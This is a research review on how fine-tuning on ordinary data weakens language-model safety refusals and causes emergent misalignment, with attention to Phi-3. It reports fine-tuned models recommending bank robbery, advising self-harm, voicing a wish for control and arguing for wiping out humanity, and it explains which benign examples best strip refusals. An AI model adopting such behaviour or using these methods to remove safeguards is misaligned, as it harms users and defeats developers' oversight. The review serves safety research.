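He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for a small part of an ordinary dataset that causes most of the damage. They removed openly harmful examples from Alpaca and Dolly, ranked the rest by similarity to known harmful examples, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100.

The resemblance is inside the model and need not be visible in the text. One of their two measures compares gradients. Suppose training takes a single small step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a harmless example $z$. The loss on a harmful example $z'$ then falls by approximately

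$$\eta \, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z').$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that makes the harmless answer more likely also makes the harmful one more likely. He and colleagues subtracted each example's gradient similarity to refusals, so the highest-ranked examples pushed the model towards harmful answers and away from refusals. Their other measure compares the model's internal representations of the end of each example.

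They tested the fine-tuned models on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-3.5 gave the most harmful score, averaged over five training runs. The released model's share was 0%.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 most similar by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 highest-ranked by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
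| 100 lowest-ranked by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The worst harmless examples in Alpaca did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which produced a rate of 65.8%. The same 100 harmless examples, chosen by their representation in Llama-2, also affected other models. They raised the rate to 57.0% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and to 49.3% for Gemma-7B, compared with 34.2%.

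### Lists and mathematics

Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or arithmetic problems. To check whether these formats were harmful in themselves, He and colleagues trained separately on 100 random list examples and 100 random mathematics examples from Alpaca. The rates were 39.4% for lists and 56.3% for mathematics, well above the 13.0% for a random mixture.

He and colleagues also took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is good evidence that format matters, because the questions were the same. They suggest that the model may learn to begin with something like "1. The first step is" instead of an apology, which fits the idea that refusals depend on an answer's first few words. Lists are also common in the data that developers use. For example, a support agent's answer about a Wi-Fi problem is often a numbered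 list of steps.

The evidence about mathematics is less consistent. Training on 100 random problems from GSM8K gave an average rate of 41.0%, but the standard deviation between runs was 17.5 points. Qi and colleagues saw very little change after fully fine-tuning the same released model on GSM8K, and Cao and colleagues found that training on mathematics changed most of the models they tested by only a few points.

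The prompt template, the fixed text that software puts around each user message in training and in use, could be one reason for the disagreement. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) refer to "the crucial role of prompt templates" in the subtitle of *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* and, according to He and colleagues, also found more harmful answers after training on GSM8K.

Gradient similarity only weakly explains why these formats do damage. The cosine similarity with the harmful gradient was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples, so all three gradients were nearly perpendicular to the harmful one. The differences are probably real, since the value for random examples varied by only about 0.003 between samples, but they may be too small to explain the results.

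### A risk score for every example

A list of the 100 worst examples doesn't tell a developer how risky the rest of a dataset is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give every example a score. They train one copy of the model towards refusal and another towards harmful answers, and record the direction in which each copy's weights moved. The score of an example $z$ is

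$$s(z) = \sum_m u_m(z) \cdot (h_m - r_m),$$

where the sum runs over the weight matrices that LoRA changes. For matrix $m$, $u_m(z)$ is the change that one training step on $z$ would make, $h_m$ is the direction towards harmful answers, and $r_m$ is the direction towards refusal. All three have length 1. Without this scaling of $u_m$, examples with short answers tend to get high scores even when they do little damage.

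The researchers ranked the examples in each dataset by score and took five subsets of 1,000, from the highest risk to the lowest. They trained a separate model on each subset, using LoRA for ten epochs. The next table gives the attack success rates for Dolly, with the ranking by He and colleagues' gradient score for comparison.

| Model and score | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
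|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, new score | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new score | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues | 56.6% | 50.4% | 35.6% | 22.2% | 16.9% |

A thousand examples from the same dataset, with the same training settings, could therefore produce an attack success rate of about 5% or about 80% in Llama-3.1-8B. The new score ranked the five subsets correctly in 10 of 12 tests. The gradient score ranked them correctly in one of six combinations of model and dataset, and for Qwen3-8B it ranked the least damaging subset as the riskiest.

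A much simpler method, ranking examples with an existing reward model, identified the riskiest and safest examples nearly as well as the new score. The reward model rates how safe a text is without using gradients. The average gap in attack success rate between the riskiest and safest subsets was 43.8 points with the reward model and 49.9 with the new score. Some of the damage may therefore come from examples in Alpaca and Dolly that are visibly a little unsafe, although researchers usually treat both datasets as harmless.

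Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also correctly ordered the subsets for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test Phi, but these results make it plausible that a developer could rank a dataset with another small model before training Phi on it.

### Random examples can be enough

Guo and colleagues tested whether damage comes only from examples whose gradients conflict with safety, in which case removing them would make a dataset safe. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. To choose the examples, they used He and colleagues' method and one from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), in which Guan, Hu and colleagues look for harmless examples with unusual gradients.

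| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Random examples | Least conflict (He) | Least conflict (Guan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Fine-tuning on random examples gave attack success rates between 63% and 83%. The six subsets that conflicted least with safety all gave rates above 52%. Five of them did less damage than random examples, and one did more. Conflict with safety therefore makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

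These results are hard to reconcile with the 3.8% that He and colleagues got from their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples. Both groups trained on 100 examples for five epochs with the same learning rate and batch size, but they used different Llama models, test requests and judges.

A comparison with the risk scores suggests that the type of training also matters. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train the same released Llama-3.1-8B on the thousand lowest-risk Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was only 0.4%. Careful data selection may protect a model much less when full fine-tuning changes the weights quickly than when training is gentler. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish this, and nobody seems to have trained on the same ranked subsets over a range of learning rates.

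### Similarity to the original safety data

The effect of a fine-tuning dataset may also depend on the data the model's developer used for safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues hypothesize that refusals wear off faster when the new task resembles the original safety data, because the model has learned to refuse only within a narrow range of examples.

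Meta has not published its safety data for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the researchers made their own safety-trained models. They trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on general instructions mixed with up to 7,774 harmful prompts and Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to them. For some versions, they kept only the 5,000 or 1,000 safety examples whose internal representations were most or least similar to those of the later task's data. They then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca or on SAMSum, the set of chat summaries, and measured the share of unsafe answers to HEx-PHI.

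| Safety examples used | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |

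In all four comparisons, the version with the least similar safety data stayed safer than the one with the most similar, by 3 to 7 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would give each difference a margin of error of about 8 points. No single comparison is convincing, then, but the fact that all four point in the same direction is better evidence.

The paper's headline difference of 10.3 points comes from a model with 13 billion parameters. After training on SAMSum, 80.3% of its answers were unsafe with the most similar safety data and 70.0% with the least similar. But the versions with similar safety data were already less safe before fine-tuning, with 16.7% of answers unsafe on average compared with 10.3%. Similarity may therefore account for only about 4 points of the difference.

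The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. Among models with 7 billion parameters, those trained on all 7,774 safety examples ended up 6 to 12 points safer than those trained on only the 5,000 examples most or least similar to the task.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found the opposite relationship. Kim, Kwak and colleagues compared three instruction datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and ORCA, with a public set of safety examples. ORCA was the most similar, yet models trained on it had attack success rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. All three similarity scores were close to zero (0.013 or less), and Kim and colleagues conclude that similarity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. They used a different similarity measure from the earlier study and did not have Meta's real safety data, so the two studies don't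 test quite the same claim.

For Phi-3, outsiders cannot check the claim at all, because Microsoft's safety data include rewritten answers and material of its own.

### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the released model would have responded to each training question. Suppose the model refuses a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one. If the training data pair that question with a helpful answer, training has to replace a refusal with an answer, just as it does when the data pair harmful requests with harmful answers. The model may learn only to answer questions of this type, or it may learn to refuse less in general, which the researchers call "safety offset learning".

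A controlled experiment with Llama-3.1-8B compared training sets that had the same harmless answers. Before fine-tuning, the released model refused similar shares of the questions in two of these sets, 91% and 94%. After equal amounts of training, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.69 for the model trained on the first set and 0.05 for the model trained on the second.

Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. The questions in the second set shared a superficial feature, so the model could learn to answer questions with that feature and keep refusing the others it had refused before. The questions in the first set shared no such feature, so the model had to become less inclined to refuse in general. A third set also had no shortcut, but the model had initially refused only 33% of its questions, and the attack success rate was 0.11, so the absence of a shortcut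 was not enough by itself to cause much damage. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences mean much.

Another experiment used four training sets with identical answers. The released model had refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in them. After training, the average harmfulness of its answers to AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. The model became more harmful when it was trained on sets with more questions it had originally refused, though an average of 2.03 is far from full assistance with every request. The study's attack success rate counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so it makes the damage look worse than the harmfulness scores do.

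A content filter would miss this risk. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples in the main dataset the researchers built to test the effect, but it flagged 0.6% of those in a cleaned version of Alpaca. The cleaned Alpaca barely affected safety: after fine-tuning on it, Llama-3.1-8B had an average harmfulness score of 1.13 on AdvBench.

The explanation does not cover every kind of harmless data that causes damage. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method ranks highest, so there were few refusals for training to overcome, but training on these examples still raised the score to 1.59.

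The experiments on safety offset learning used only Llama and Qwen models, so we can only infer whether it affects Phi-3. It might, because Phi-3-mini refused about ten times as many of XSTest's safe prompts as Llama-3-Instruct did. A developer's data are therefore more likely to contain, even by accident, harmless questions that Phi-3 would have refused, perhaps about pest control or drug doses. If a developer fine-tunes Phi-3 specifically to stop it refusing such questions, they would make up almost all of the training data.

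For most datasets the effect is probably small. Phi-3-mini would presumably refuse questions about Xbox consoles far less often than it refused the safe prompts in XSTest. When Wang, Hu and colleagues varied the share of refusal-prone examples in a set of 1,000, the attack success rate was 0.11 when a tenth of the examples were refusal-prone and 0.94 when all of them were. Most of the increase came above a share of 70%. A developer can roughly gauge the risk by running the training questions through the released Phi-3 and counting the refusals.

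### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues repeated their Alpaca training of the released Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA. The table compares the results with those of full fine-tuning.

| Training | Examples | Attack success rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
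| LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

With 100 examples, full fine-tuning removed most of the refusals and LoRA removed none. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. LoRA therefore seems to slow the damage without preventing it. This fits the high attack success rates Fraser and colleagues got from LoRA runs on larger datasets.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because LoRA and full fine-tuning used different learning rates and batch sizes. The short LoRA run made about 20 updates and may simply have changed the model very little, as the nearly constant MMLU score suggests. LoRA's advantage lasted longer in Qwen2.5-7B. With 5,000 examples, that model's attack success rate was 9.1% after LoRA and 57.9% after full fine-tuning.

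LoRA training on small specialist datasets also seems fairly safe. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) trained the released Llama-3.1-8B on roughly 500 legal questions, 500 on cybersecurity and 1,100 on electrical engineering. Three automatic jailbreak methods drew out harmful answers with an average success rate of 18.8% before training and between 20.0% and 21.7% afterwards. MMLU accuracy stayed at 68%.

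Pandey and colleagues describe this as increased vulnerability, but the evidence for an increase is weak. The reported rates are consistent with 80 prompts per method, so the rise after legal training would be 7 more successes in 240 attempts. The researchers also stopped each training run once the loss reached a fixed level, which may have kept training short.

### Were the settings too aggressive?

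Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples removed almost a third of Llama-3.1-8B's advantage over guessing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A developer who ran such a test would probably reject this model and try a lower learning rate, so 75.4% is a poor estimate of the damage from competent fine-tuning.

However, general damage does not fully explain the lost refusals. The same training on 100 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples raised Llama's attack success rate to 44.8% and lowered its MMLU accuracy by 3.3 points. A developer who tested only general knowledge might have accepted either model.

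Guo and colleagues also compared refusals with another behaviour learned through fine-tuning. They trained both models on SciQ, the set of science questions, and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on SciQ fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. The attack success rate changed much more, which supports the view that refusals are unusually fragile. But a multiple-choice score and a refusal rate measure different things, and the same small shift in a model may affect one far more than the other.

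### Learning rate and batch size

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the harm that other researchers attribute to harmless data. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca with different settings and tested each version on harmful requests. To check that the model still learned from gentler training, they also used MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

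| Training data | Settings | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Standard | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best found | 4.6% | 4.89 |
| Alpaca | Standard | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best found | 8.1% | 4.67 |

With the best settings, the attack success rate fell by more than half for both datasets. Answer quality rose slightly for Dolly and fell slightly for Alpaca.

Lower learning rates reduced the damage, as would be expected if large steps move the weights out of the region where the model still refuses harmful requests. At a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the attack success rate stayed high regardless of how long training lasted. Larger batches also helped. Each update follows the average gradient of a batch, and the peculiarities of single examples cancel out more when the batch is larger. Developers without enough memory for large batches can get the same effect through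 gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before updating the weights.

For a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean fewer updates, so a model might stay safe only because it has trained less. Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs to compensate.

Other studies broadly agree about the learning rate. Guan and colleagues report that harmfulness rises with the learning rate and levels off above about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Guo and colleagues used this rate for full fine-tuning, which is another sign that their results are near the upper end of the possible damage.

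The effect of batch size is less clear. Smaller batches tended to do more damage in experiments by He and colleagues, but Guan and colleagues found the most damage at batch sizes between 10 and 20 when they trained on 100 selected Dolly examples.

### Weight averaging and the results for Phi-3

Kim and colleagues also tried an exponential moving average of the weights. During training, the software keeps a second set of weights $\bar\theta$ and updates it after each step by the rule

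$$\bar\theta_t = \eta \, \bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\, \theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the ordinary fine-tuned weights and $\eta$ is now the share of the old average that the software keeps. The purpose is to hold the result closer to the released model. For Llama on Dolly, this reduced the attack success rate to 2.7%, with an MT-Bench score of 4.33.

The printed formula does not explain such a large effect. Kim and colleagues got that result with $\eta = 0.25$. After $t$ updates, the released weights make up $\eta^t$ of the average, which is less than 0.1% after five updates. The average should therefore be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned weights. The software that produced the results probably did something the formula leaves out, so a developer who implements the formula as printed may not get the same protection.

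The study includes a Phi-3 model with about 3 billion parameters, presumably Phi-3-mini, which the researchers trained on Dolly. The results are among the most direct evidence of how much training settings matter for Phi.

| Test | Standard settings | Best settings found | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts (WildJailbreak) | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |
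| Toxic continuations (RealToxicityPrompts) | 9.4% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Harmless prompts (higher is better) | 82.9% | 77.6% | 78.6% |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA, higher is better) | 37.3% | 40.6% | 62.2% |

The results do not include the released Phi-3, so they don't show how much of the 49.0% came from fine-tuning. But the models in the first two columns started from the same weights and trained on the same data, so the difference of about 31 points on AdvBench must come from the settings, apart from any chance variation between runs. The 1.5% after weight averaging also suggests that the released model complied with few of these requests, since averaging is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

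Some of the improvement may come from greater caution towards all requests. Phi-3 scored about 5 points lower on harmless prompts with the best settings than with the standard ones. It refused too many harmless requests before fine-tuning, and gentler training may have preserved those refusals along with the ones Microsoft wanted.

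## Can training on one narrow task cause misbehaviour elsewhere?

Besides weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests, fine-tuning can make it give harmful answers to harmless ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

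### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks whose answers contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then responded to questions unrelated to programming by advising some users to give themselves electric shocks, recommending violence as a way to make money quickly and arguing for wiping out humanity.

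A version of GPT-4o trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained a version on the insecure code with prompts that said it was for a security course. Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the misalignment disappeared, although the code was nearly identical. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the misalignment, and what it implied about the writer's intentions seemed to matter too.

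A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 on alignment counted as misaligned. These made up 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. On the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. The difference was largest when they asked the model for its wish or what it would do as ruler of the world, and small when they told it they were bored. Testing only refusals would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because the insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the released model.

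### Bad advice and smaller models

Models trained on insecure code sometimes give incoherent answers, which makes misalignment harder to judge. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, therefore used three other datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports recklessly. They worked with models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and that 99% of its answers were coherent. The effect appeared even with a rank-1 LoRA, which would have only 6,144 trainable parameters if applied to one of Phi-3-mini's square attention matrices.

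Schreiber and Goldstein also found that bad advice affects small models. They trained 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, including a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Their test included questions about safety and harm, so some of the misalignment they measured may be the trained behaviour itself rather than misbehaviour elsewhere.

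Domingues and colleagues dealt with that problem by removing test questions on the same subject as the training data. They trained eight released models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including dangerous content, deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. If $r$ is the rate of one kind before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

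the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that training filled. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The table averages this score over all behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Average $\Delta$ | Change in capability (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
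| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Both Gemma-3 models misbehaved more after training while refusing slightly more often, which is further evidence that emergent misalignment and lost refusals are separate faults. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shift. But the score covers false statements and flattery as well as hostility, and some of the increase in Ministral and Gemma-3-4B may come from the drop in their general ability.

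Even training on wrong trivia answers can cause misbehaviour elsewhere. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 incorrect trivia answers. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.07 before this training. It rose to 0.80 in the full model, 0.60 in the mini version and 0.73 in the nano version. After training on insecure code, the average was 0.39. These scores exaggerate typical behaviour because the researchers kept only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Many prompts also invited insults or stereotypes, so some of the rise may reflect weaker refusals.

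### Why insecure code often has no effect

The results for insecure code look very different. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both random seeds. Three more were affected with only one seed. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the closest in size to Phi-3-mini, showed no effect.

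Differences in training data explain most of the disagreement with Turner and colleagues. Llama-3.3-70B is a useful test case because researchers have trained it on both kinds of data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training it on insecure code had no consistent effect. Training it on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

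Some of this difference comes from the format of the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Misalignment tests are mostly requests for advice or opinions, so training examples written as advice resemble the tests more closely. Developers' data are often written as advice too, as in the Xbox support dialogues.

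The results also depend on the test questions. Across the eight models in the table above, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Schreiber and Goldstein instead used 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Using this test probably didn't hide a large effect, because in GPT-4o it showed a difference nearly as large as the original questions did (0.60 standard deviations compared with 0.78).

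The definition of a consistent effect was also strict. Llama-3.1-70B did not meet it because one of its two seeds gave a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Counting very low scores instead of comparing averages did not change which models met the definition, so the cut-off for a single answer explains little.

Differences in training length are harder to assess. Schreiber and Goldstein made 43 updates with 128 examples each. Vaugrante and colleagues trained for three epochs on 6,000 code examples with a batch size of 1, which comes to about 18,000 updates. The learning rates also differed, so the number of updates alone does not show which models were trained more heavily.

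For insecure code, severity rose with model size across the 12 open models and GPT-4o ($r = 0.67$), with size accounting for about 45% of the variation ($r^2$). The correlation depends heavily on a few models with 200 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a change above 200 billion.

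For medical advice the correlation was even stronger, at 0.90. Small models therefore seem to be less severely affected by bad advice, although every model was affected.

### Stopping training early

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task after 8 of 40 updates, before misalignment appeared. Of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, five could have been stopped before it appeared with at least 90% of the task learned. The other two had learned 75% and 87% by that point. The average was 93%.

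By "overtrained", Schreiber and Goldstein mean that training continued after the model had mostly learned the task, even if it saw the data only once. OpenAI does not provide copies of GPT-4o from the middle of training, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

The task in these experiments was writing insecure code, so the 93% measures how well the models learned the flaw. A high figure is reassuring for someone who wants a model with one unusual skill, for instance to generate test cases for security software, but a developer whose data contain errors by accident would want the model to learn none of them.

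Early stopping did not prevent misalignment in models fine-tuned on medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the total fall in training loss, and no model could reach 90% of that fall without becoming misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar link between learning and misalignment when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on bad financial advice. They tried various learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would let the model learn the advice with less damage elsewhere, but none did. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. On tests with at least 200 questions, no run beat one with a higher loss by more than about 4 points out of 100 on safety. With only 24 questions, the largest such gap was almost 19 points, which would have wrongly suggested that a schedule had worked.

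Stopping training early can also leave hidden misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tested versions of Qwen3-235B with system prompts telling them to be malicious, evil or careless about security. The copy from early in training gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early copy behaved more like the secure-code version.

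### A character already present in the model

According to the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to continue text by many kinds of speaker, including malicious and sarcastic ones. If it is then fine-tuned on bad answers, writing more like one of these speakers makes those answers more probable, which lowers the loss. Such a speaker would also write differently about other subjects, so the model's behaviour changes there too.

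Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for characters represented inside GPT-4o. This second network describes the model's internal state as a combination of a few patterns from a collection of 2.1 million. They checked which patterns became stronger after training on bad answers. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the released GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

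The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so fine-tuning can cause misalignment without undoing learned refusals.

Nadaf found related evidence in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in its internal states came from the description. The main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

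Nadaf then tested whether these directions cause misalignment. If $h$ is an internal state and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the operation

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

removes the part of $h$ that lies along them. Applying it throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless direction to the untrained model instead raised its rate to 45.4%.

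These effects are large, but the first result has a serious weakness. The model also failed to learn to give the bad advice, so the operation may simply have prevented it from learning the training task. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

Nadaf's results also cast doubt on the role of intention in smaller models. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the Qwen model's answers were misaligned. That rose to between 4.5% and 8.0% when the prompts presented the code as educational, whereas in GPT-4o the educational version was safer.

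Li and colleagues argue that misalignment does not come from a single evil character shared across models. They compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. Training on medical and financial advice produced similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but training on medical advice and insecure code produced unrelated ones (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from a model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

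They also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that the released model represents as similar to the training data. The average correlation between distance from the data and harmfulness was −0.73. This was calculated from averages of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such pattern on average, but results varied widely between models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, for example, the correlation was −0.66 with an evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

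The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the released model partly determines where misbehaviour appears. Before any bad training, its internal state on reading a question predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were. On the larger question sets, the fine-tuned models tended to do worse where the pretrained model had done worse, though the correlation was only about 0.3.

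A change in the model's character is consistent with these findings if training strengthens several traits to different degrees and some questions bring out those traits more than others. This explanation fits the evidence much better than a single general switch from good to evil. Wang and colleagues found ten patterns that influenced misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations.

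### Phi models and data with ordinary mistakes

Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-4, the successor to Phi-3-medium, on risky financial advice and bad medical advice. They plot its harmlessness scores against its training loss but don't report misalignment rates. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Phi-3 or Phi-3.5. Training on bad advice affected other models with 4 billion parameters, so it would probably affect Phi-3-mini too.

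Most developers would not deliberately train on harmful advice, but their data may contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad answers. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, while with code it took 75% bad answers. The toxic persona was already more active at 5%, a level at which the test detected no misbehaviour. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than absurd ones, so checking the data only for obvious nonsense is not enough.

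Mixing ordinary chat into the training data may reduce this misbehaviour. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on Turner and colleagues' three datasets, each mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Only one of the six models was clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

Training on mistakes that people make naturally seems less dangerous than training on the synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real software vulnerabilities and poor human answers to mathematics questions. When the model remained coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. Some less coherent versions gave more misaligned answers, but so did versions trained on good human answers. The toxic persona was not very active in either group.

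Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones caused some too. Training on unfamiliar human writing may disrupt a model's behaviour even when the writing is correct. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o lightly reword human answers before training on them, the resulting models were more coherent and less misaligned.

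If a few answers in a support dataset give the wrong Wi-Fi settings, the model may repeat the errors, but the developer has little reason to expect it to become hostile. A dataset with hundreds of wrong drug doses is much more like the ones that caused misalignment, even if a faulty script produced the errors by accident.

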